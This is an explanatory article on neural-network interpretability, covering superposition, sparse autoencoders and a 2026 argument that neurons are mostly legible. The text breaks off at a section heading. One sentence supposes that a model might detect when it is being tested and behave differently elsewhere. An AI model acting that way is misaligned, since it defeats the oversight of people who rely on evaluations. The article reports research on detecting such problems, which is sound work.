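# Whether neural networks are less of a black box than assumed, and whether AI research agents can speed up the work of understanding them

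## What it means to call a neural network a black box

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little, over many examples, until the outputs are good. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are based on large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. The engineers who build these models understand the training procedure because they wrote it, but they may have little idea what a model has learned. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of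 technology."

Interpretability research tries to make neural networks less opaque. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, examines the weights and intermediate numbers inside a network to work out how it produces its outputs. Behavioural testing, by contrast, compares only inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this as treating the model as a black box.

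### Four meanings of "black box"

The phrase covers at least four complaints about neural networks, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

The simplest meaning is lack of access. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are opaque because a company keeps them secret and models that are too complex for anyone to understand. One program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex. Anyone who uses a commercial language model through its maker's interface likewise sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. But Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, points out that this is a limit of access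 and not of the technology. Anyone who has the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability*, an essay from a company that specialises in this research, also argues that all the information is there for anyone who knows how to look.

Interpreting a neural network's internal numbers is harder than obtaining them. A person with the weights can compute every intermediate number exactly, and *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep networks are "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense. But the numbers may have no meaning that a person can read. Knowing that one unit in the twentieth layer has the value 3.1 is uninformative without knowing what a high value of that unit indicates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,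 2026) starts from this difficulty, describing a model's internal state as rich in information but opaque to a human reader in the form of raw numbers. Training raises a similar problem, since designers can have full access to the process and still not understand how the network learns, according to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026).

Even if every part had a short and accurate label, we might still be unable to explain how the parts together produce a whole behaviour, such as writing a working program or refusing a dangerous request. Henry compares this to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 nerve cells biologists mapped completely in the 1980s and still argue about. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies the philosopher Kathleen Creel's terms for this difference to deep networks. A system has algorithmic transparency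 if we can identify the high-level rules it follows, and structural transparency if we can see how its components carry out those rules. The paper argues that deep networks lack both, and that finding their high-level rules is impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, because researchers have worked out some mechanisms in considerable detail (an example follows). Experiments will have to show how far such work can go, and the results so far are often partial. Barez and colleagues give the example of a study in which researchers find a layer that retrieves facts about Paris but can't tell whether other parts of the network do the same job alongside it.

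Finally, an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold for the inputs researchers studied but fail on others. The model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere, or meet a situation unlike anything in its training. This matters most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's founding hopes was to predict harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it in use. Explanations do not automatically make this possible. Barez and colleagues note that changing a mechanism can have the expected effect in one setting but not in another.

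The dispute that began in October 2026 is mainly about whether the individual parts of a network have meanings people can understand, and whether understanding those parts is enough to explain what the network does. Access to the networks is hardly at issue, since the main experiments use models with public weights.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

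Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each position separately. They transform what is already in the vector, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there. Since every component adds to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus the sum of all contributions, and a researcher can ask of any component what it put in. (Transformers also rescale the vector between steps, which makes this bookkeeping slightly approximate.)

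An MLP layer consists of hidden units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs a single number, its activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when this number is far from zero. Even Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 36 MLP layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all.

Neurons are a natural place to look for readable parts. The MLP layer applies a nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line) to each neuron separately, which makes each neuron a distinct unit of the computation. The individual numbers in the residual stream are not distinct in this way, because one could rotate the stream's coordinate system and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. The separate treatment of neurons is a reason to expect them to carry individual meanings, but it doesn't prove that they do.

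### The arithmetic of one neuron

In older networks a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, typically, replaces a negative result with zero. Most recent language models use a gated design, often the variant called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has three lists of weights. Two of them, *gate* and *up*, determine the activation. With *x* for the residual stream as it enters the layer, and a dot for the operation of multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

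activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

The function SiLU, also called Swish, is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to almost nothing, so it works as a soft gate. The third list is the neuron's output vector, and the neuron adds

activation × output vector

to the residual stream. The output vector is fixed once training ends. Whatever the input, the neuron can only add more or less of this one vector, or subtract it.

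Take a stream of three numbers instead of thousands, and a neuron with gate = (1, 0.5, 0.5), up = (0.5, 0, −0.5) and output vector (0, 1, −0.5). If x is (2, 1, −1), then gate · x = 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. The other factor is up · x = 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The activation is 1.76 × 1.5, or about 2.64, and the neuron adds 2.64 × (0, 1, −0.5) = (0, 2.64, −1.32). The stream becomes (2, 3.64, −2.32). Two other inputs show what else the same neuron can do:

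| x | gate · x | SiLU(gate · x) | up · x | activation | added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 | (0, 2.64, −1.32) |
| (1, 1, 3) | 3 | 2.86 | −1 | −2.86 | (0, −2.86, 1.43) |
| (−4, 1, −1) | −4 | −0.07 | −1.5 | 0.11 | (0, 0.11, −0.05) |

In the middle row the gate is open but the second factor is negative, so the neuron fires negatively and pushes the stream the opposite way. In the last row the gate is nearly shut, so the neuron has little effect. Because a gated neuron can fire strongly with either sign, and may do so on quite different inputs, some researchers study each sign as a separate unit, which they call a pole. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting such neurons, goes further and separates all four combinations of signs that the two factors can have.

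### What makes a neuron fire, and what it writes

A researcher can study a neuron from the input side or the output side of the formula. The more common method is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they share. The other is to examine how the output vector changes the model's predictions when the neuron adds, or "writes", it to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, takes this second approach and treats a neuron as adding a fixed vector, scaled according to the context.

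The two views can disagree. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, whose output vector closely matches the model's own representation of the word "again". Its gate and up weights point the opposite way, towards "minus again", so the weights alone do not show whether it fires when "again" is a likely next word or an unlikely one. The strongest positive activations with the gate open showed no pattern and fell on words as unrelated as "door" and the end of "volcanoes". Someone who looked only at the largest activations would have concluded that the neuron was unreadable. With the gate open and the other factor negative, which happened 67.7 per cent of the time, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron's role became clear only when both factors were negative, in about 17 per cent of cases. Their product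 is then positive, and the neuron strengthens "again" where it is a plausible next word, for example after "once".

In an earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the same researchers measured how similar each neuron's output vector is to its input weights. Some neurons act on the concept they detect, but others write in an unrelated direction, so a list of the passages that strongly activate them is little help in working out their effect.

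The website *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) demonstrates the output side for every neuron in Qwen3-8B. It records how the model answers "Who are you?" when a neuron's output vector is added to the residual stream, and again when the vector is subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Adding the vector of one neuron in layer 7 made it answer that it was a smallpox virus. These changes were roughly as large as the stream itself, so the replies show what a vector can do when it dominates the stream, which is quite different from what the neuron does in ordinary use.

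### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either in one neuron or in a direction across many. One example is whether a passage is Python code. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a university course page, describes work that found single neurons for this feature in language models.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that look unrelated. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires that both responses also influence what the model does. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

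If neurons mix features, one way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second model, trained to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary that it learns. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. However, the researcher is then studying an approximation of the network, which has errors of its own.

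A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example in language models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads. If a text has mentioned "Zadie Okafor" and the model has just read "Zadie" again, the circuit raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token. The first head records at each token which token came before it, and the second uses those records to find what followed "Zadie" last time.

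Researchers use ablation to check whether a component matters. They switch it off, usually by setting it to zero, and see what changes. Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Removing a single unit that responded to snow cut its accuracy on "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. The unit contributed, but the modest drop suggests that the network had other ways to identify a ski resort.

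### Two claims from 2026

Cammarata's essay claims that most neurons in modern networks are legible, meaning that a short statement can describe a neuron well enough to predict its behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim on a large language model. If the claim is right, much of the field has spent years building substitutes for neurons that it could have interpreted directly.

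The other claim is that AI research agents can speed up this work. These agents are AI models that propose hypotheses, run experiments and revise their conclusions with little human help. Even a small model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for any human team to study one at a time. Research agents might be able to do so, and might also speed up the wider work of making AI systems safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, think such a speed-up is possible but warn that it is hard to measure.

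## Superposition, and why single neurons were thought unreadable

In 2022 and 2023, the view spread through the field that researchers can't read a language model's neurons one at a time, because superposition packs in so many features that any single neuron looks like a jumble. Support for this view came from a theory about overlapping features and from two attempts to score how readable neurons are.

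### A toy model of overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew every feature in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into h, a shorter list of m numbers, and then rebuild the original:

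h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. The bias b is a constant added to each output, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

How much feature j disturbs the output for feature i depends on the dot product of their directions. Features with perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero and do not disturb each other, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. Any further feature has to overlap with others and disturb their outputs whenever it is on. Elhage and colleagues call this effect "interference".

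Without the ReLU, overlap never helps, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on how sparse the features are. In a test with 20 features and five dimensions, a network whose features were always on behaved like the network without the ReLU and kept five. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, at first by pairing features that pointed in opposite directions.

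### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave a network only two dimensions to represent five equally important features, each on 5 per cent of the time, and the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. The arithmetic is simplest if each feature is either off (0) or fully on (1). In this example, every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their dot product is 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, so their dot product is 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171.

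Suppose only feature 1 is on. Its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Each of its two neighbours gets 0.447 of leakage, which the bias cancels. The other two outputs are −1.171 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU sets to zero. The network has exactly recovered the one active feature out of five from two numbers.

This stops working when two features are on together:

| Features on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
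|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbours reinforce each other, so both come out too strong. Features 1 and 3 push each other below zero and vanish, while feature 2, which lies between them and is off, receives leakage from both and appears at 0.447. (Recovery is also exact only at full strength. A lone feature with the value 0.5 comes out at about 0.28, and networks trained on graded values learn a slighter bias.)

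The pentagon is worth using if these mistakes are rare. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together (a collision) in only about 2.3 per cent of inputs. The total squared error then averages about 0.03, compared with about 0.14 for a network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three. If each feature is on half the time, collisions are common, and the pentagon's error is about 1.5, compared with 0.75 for the other network. So overlap works better when features are rare, because the ReLU and the bias remove most of the interference from a single feature and leave only the collisions.

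Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since a language model may contain information about them even though their names appear far less than once in a million tokens. Language models therefore have the conditions that favoured overlap between features in the toy model. But the researchers wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

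### Overlapping directions and mixed neurons

Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. Superposition means that a space holds more features than it has dimensions, while polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition can occur without neurons, as in the pentagon, whose two hidden numbers pass through no activation function. As with the residual stream, one could rotate the whole pentagon without changing any output.

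Superposition can cause polysemanticity, but a neuron can also respond to several features for other reasons. For example, one neuron might encode the sum of two features and another their difference. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Bricken and colleagues give a different example in their work on sparse autoencoders. In it, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts that token perfectly, but three tokens remain possible in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, two tokens remain possible in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the mixed neuron predicts better. The team had hoped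 to prevent polysemanticity by training networks in which only one neuron fired at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully readable language models.

When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, which gave it real neurons, many of those neurons represented a single feature, so the results did not imply that every neuron is a mixture. More neurons became polysemantic as the features grew sparser, and both kinds could exist in the same network. In a related toy model, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the main feature, so it seems to represent only that feature to anyone who checks only the top examples. This problem affected how later researchers measured readability.

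### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon only stores and retrieves features. A stronger claim is that networks also compute in superposition, meaning they calculate more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. If they do, mixed neurons are part of how the calculation works, and a list of what each neuron responds to would explain little.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which a network can compute with two neurons per feature because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features. When the features were common, the network used each neuron for one feature. When the features were rare enough, it computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons, using individual neurons for several features.

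In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study how a network can compute the logical AND of pairs of features, which is true when both features are on. Among m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 only if both features are on. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether features 1 and 2 are both on, they average the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. Some of these neurons may also pick up a third active feature, but if only a few features are ever on at once, this is rare and the average is close to correct.

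This method needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Even when the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as m^(2/3) according to the paper's abstract, and as √m according to one of its theorems. Both rates omit logarithmic factors and apply to very large m, so we can't use them to calculate how many neurons a network with 1,000 features would need. Each neuron in the construction responds to an arbitrary set of pairs, which makes it about as unreadable as a neuron can be.

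The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Hänni and colleagues argue that training may do so, because they also prove that one can read all the ANDs off a wide enough layer with random weights. I think this is weak evidence, since the result holds even for a network that has learned nothing, and being able to extract a quantity from a network does not show that the network uses it.

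 Trained networks have computed in superposition on toy tasks such as the absolute value, but neither paper shows a trained language model doing so.

### The scores of 2023

Two studies from 2023 seemed to confirm that neurons in language models were mostly unreadable. The larger one, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to examine all 307,200 MLP neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Cammarata, who now argues that neurons are legible, proposed using GPT-4 for this. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations.

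The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7 per cent of the total. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI noted that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

The 1.7 per cent figure depends on the explainer as well as the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and its scores rose when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. More capable explainer models also scored higher on average. Each explanation was a short description of the text that makes a neuron fire, and did not cover the neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI acknowledged that a low score could mean that a neuron mixes many concepts, or that it represents one concept that people have no word for.

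Bricken and colleagues relied on human judgement instead. In their one-layer transformer, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One author scored neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Scores ran from 0 to 14, with higher scores going to confident, specific interpretations that fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. To avoid being misled by the strongest activations, the team drew examples evenly from the whole range of activation levels.

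The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess what it represented. The median for the autoencoder's features was 12. A weak explainer model can't account for this large difference. But the result rests on one annotator and 412 scored ranges of activation, from 162 features and neurons, in a model far smaller than any in practical use. A layer with only 512 neurons to represent all written text is also unusually likely to make concepts share neurons. The study gave good reason to doubt that single neurons in that model were readable, but researchers had much less evidence about large models.

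### The turn to sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that overlap, one might find the directions after training and leave the model as it is. Sparse autoencoders attempt this. For a vector of neuron activations x, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of feature strengths f and uses it to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty, λ Σ|fᵢ|, which pushes most feature strengths to zero. There are more features than neurons, so many combinations of features could rebuild the same x. The penalty steers training towards a combination with few active features, on the assumption that the model's real features are sparse.

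One feature that Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron picked out Arabic script in this way. The one that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining neurons one by one would have missed the feature. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model uses it.

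*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from a separate group, also reported features with single meanings and predictable effects on the output. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported that OpenAI had scaled the method up to 16 million features in GPT-4 by June 2024, and called the features "oft-interpretable".

The weaknesses were visible early. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the layer's benefit to its predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5 per cent, but it had 256 features for every neuron. The number of features for the same kind of text also depended on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. One with 4,096 entries had three, and one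 with 16,384 had many more. It was unclear which of these counts, if any, reflected how the model itself represented base64.

The autoencoder's features for a transformer with shuffled weights got a higher median score from the automated interpreter than its features for the trained transformer. Many of the shuffled network's features fired on only one token, which made them easy to describe and predict. Human scoring favoured the trained model, but the automated scores show that a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network has learned.

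### Practical tests

By 2025 researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders helped with tasks people cared about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected that a probe using a few autoencoder features would rely less on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They tested this on new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

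The autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and used much less compute. The team also found that features that looked interpretable often failed to fire when they should have. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. After these results, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

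Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, came to a similar conclusion from a wider set of probing tasks. Simple baselines exposed spurious correlations and poor-quality data about as well as autoencoders, which had at first seemed good at this. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, adds that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately but aren't reliably more useful. Developers had been using reconstruction accuracy as a measure of their progress, and this result undermines it.

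Unlike an autoencoder, however, a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. An autoencoder may still help someone look for a problem that nobody has thought to label, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out other applications. The results also don't show that neurons would have done better, since the winning probes used directions across the whole layer. But they did remove much of the practical case for treating autoencoder features as the proper replacement for neurons.

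### When features occur together

In the pentagon example, features are independent, so any feature could sit at any corner with the same result. Words in real text are not independent, and Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that related features clustered together instead of spreading out evenly.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of toy network on real text. Each feature records whether one of 10,000 common words occurs in a passage, so the features are known in advance but have realistic correlations. They found that interference could help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network gave them similar directions, so the presence of "December" counted as evidence for "Christmas". In the pentagon, features that often occur together are better placed as neighbours, where they strengthen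 each other, than where they cancel out.

The effect was strong for some words. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false alarms in passages about similar subjects. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, in line with how often the months appear near one another in text. A decoder without a ReLU could recover the months almost perfectly, although none of their directions were perpendicular.

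Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement mainly when space was very tight or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. Filtering out interference requires squared weights that add up to roughly the number of features, but sharing directions among correlated features can reduce that total to the number of dimensions. Both methods appeared in the same network. In one version with 800 dimensions, by the researchers' threshold, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

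The way a network packs its features is therefore at least partly predictable from its training data. This does not make neurons readable, because this toy model, like the pentagon, has directions but no hidden neurons. Features that share a neuron may also be statistically related in a way that is hard to recognise as a shared meaning. Bricken and colleagues suggest, for instance, that different languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because they so rarely occur together.

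## The argument that neural networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata helped establish the belief that neurons mix unrelated features, which began with image models. In an October 2026 essay, he took it back and proposed, as a working hypothesis, that neural networks are already "clean". By this he means that the features sharing a neuron nearly always belong together, though a clean neuron may still have more than one job. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons instead of training a second model to untangle them.

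He makes four claims. Researchers misread the two examples that first persuaded the field. Design faults, rather than a shortage of neurons, made the late layers of the network those examples came from hard to read. In a current language model, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job. Most of the remaining mixtures grew out of a single concept during training. The arguments about image models mainly weaken the case for the older view, so the claims about language models need separate evidence.

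### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was the early field's main test case. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined its neurons and weights one at a time and found much of the network surprisingly approachable. They could see how it built a circle detector from curves, or a dog's head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Neuron 55 in layer 4e seemed to be an exception, since it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Three years later, Bricken and colleagues cited this neuron in the introduction to their Transformer Circuits Thread paper as evidence that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

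The older reading relied on feature visualization. This technique starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a neuron's activation, until the image shows what the neuron responds to most. When researchers generated several different pictures for one neuron, some looked like cat faces, some like cars and some like furry legs. They expected that a neuron responding to something cats and cars share would produce a picture of that shared feature. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, still says that, as far as anyone can tell, a shared feature does not explain why the neuron responds to both.

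Cammarata now thinks there is a shared feature, a V shape. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, the neuron fires for pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapered fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it. Cammarata attributes the mistake to the old tool, feature visualization. It takes shortcuts, and because InceptionV1 was trained on so many photographs of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appear in the pictures whether or not they are needed to activate the neuron. His team made the procedure follow the patterns of activation that real photographs produce, and looked at what most suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it.

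The flames and fireboats are the best evidence for the new reading, because nobody who thought of this as a neuron for cats and cars would have expected them. The separate pictures of cats, cars and legs are weaker evidence against it than they seemed. A procedure designed to produce varied pictures will vary everything except what activates the neuron, and a V common to all of them would be easy to overlook. Still, anyone who has already seen the images that activate a neuron most strongly can usually think of some shape that fits them. A stricter test would check that plain drawings of Vs activate the neuron and that photographs of cats and cars containing no V do not.

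The response to round shapes adds less support. InceptionV1 has an older kind of neuron that replaces negative results with zero, so the next layer receives the same zero for a wheel as for a blank wall. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this problem for the whole network and adds that the images that most excite a neuron and those that most inhibit it are often visually unrelated, particularly in later layers. Suppressing round shapes may help this neuron pick out pointed ones, but later layers can't use it to detect round ones.

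### The car-to-dog circuit

The other founding example matters more for superposition because it seemed to show a network storing a feature for later use. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in which InceptionV1 builds a car feature from parts such as wheels and windows. Later in the network, this feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it.

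A made-up case shows how this would work. Suppose three neurons each respond with strength 2 to a dog in a different pose, and a car activates all three with strength 1. A later neuron computes ReLU(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 2), where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three activations:

| Image | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in pose 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two dogs, in poses 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

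The later neuron fires for a car but not for a single dog. It also fires by mistake when two dogs appear together, which does little harm if such photographs are rare. Without a later neuron of this kind, the network would gain nothing from storing "car" in neurons that detect dogs.

Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination." According to Leiphone, he returned to the circuit with AI research agents, which traced its gradients and ablated parts of it. He concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. Dogs dominated the old visualizations because the training data contained far more dogs than cars. The car signal picks up the information "facing front" at these neurons, then flows to the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

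Later circuits do use these neurons, but the two readings differ on what information the neurons provide. On the older reading, their combination alone means "car", whereas on Cammarata's, each neuron means "facing front" and the car circuit combines this with separate evidence such as wheels and windows. Ablation can test which is right. If the network stores cars in these neurons, removing the neurons should stop it from recognising cars. If the evidence of wheels and windows comes through other neurons, the network should still recognise cars but get worse at distinguishing front views from side views.

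Cammarata also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. This is a gap in the evidence, because the field took the car circuit as an example of something common. But the gap may exist partly because most researchers turned from studying neurons to studying learned features.

Correcting two famous errors doesn't tell us how common mixed neurons are, and the case for them never depended on those two examples. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models had found some polysemantic (mixed) ones. In 2023, researchers studying language models showed one neuron that fired on six unrelated word sequences and another that fired only on French.

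### Retraining InceptionV1

Early researchers estimated that they could make sense of only 5 per cent of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, according to Leiphone. Superposition offered a natural explanation, which was that the network had run out of neurons and begun using the same ones to represent unrelated things.

Cammarata says that design faults in the architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

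This is the essay's strongest experiment because it holds the network's size fixed. If a shortage of neurons had forced the mixtures, the retrained network should have had them too. It is less clear how much the architecture helped, because the tools also changed. Leiphone reports that the new tools made the original InceptionV1 much more readable as well, so the architecture can account for only part of the rise from 5 to 99 per cent.

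The last layer of an image classifier may also be an easy place to find clean neurons. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons, and its training set, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories, so there is about one neuron per category. A language model has to represent far more things than it has neurons. In reply to this kind of worry, Cammarata says he trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller versions made coarser distinctions, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car, but they did not mix cars with something unrelated. In the larger versions, separate neurons covered particular cars.

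In a more extreme test, described by Leiphone, he narrowed an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information can't bypass the layer. All ten neurons were legible. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two more covered round shapes.

The squeezed layer is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, overlapping features helped only when the features were rare. Curves appear somewhere in almost every photograph, so the theory does not clearly predict that curve features would overlap in layer 3b. Rare features would be a better test, and language models have many more of them.

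It would also help to know whether later layers can still recover a curve's angle from the ten neurons together. If they can, the layer carries information that no single neuron holds, even though each of the ten is legible. Accurate descriptions of each neuron would then miss part of what the layer does.

Changing a model's architecture does not always produce clean neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still were not clean. Their change was very different from Cammarata's, but their result is a reason not to assume that his fix for an image model explains anything about language models.

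### What the 90 per cent figure counts

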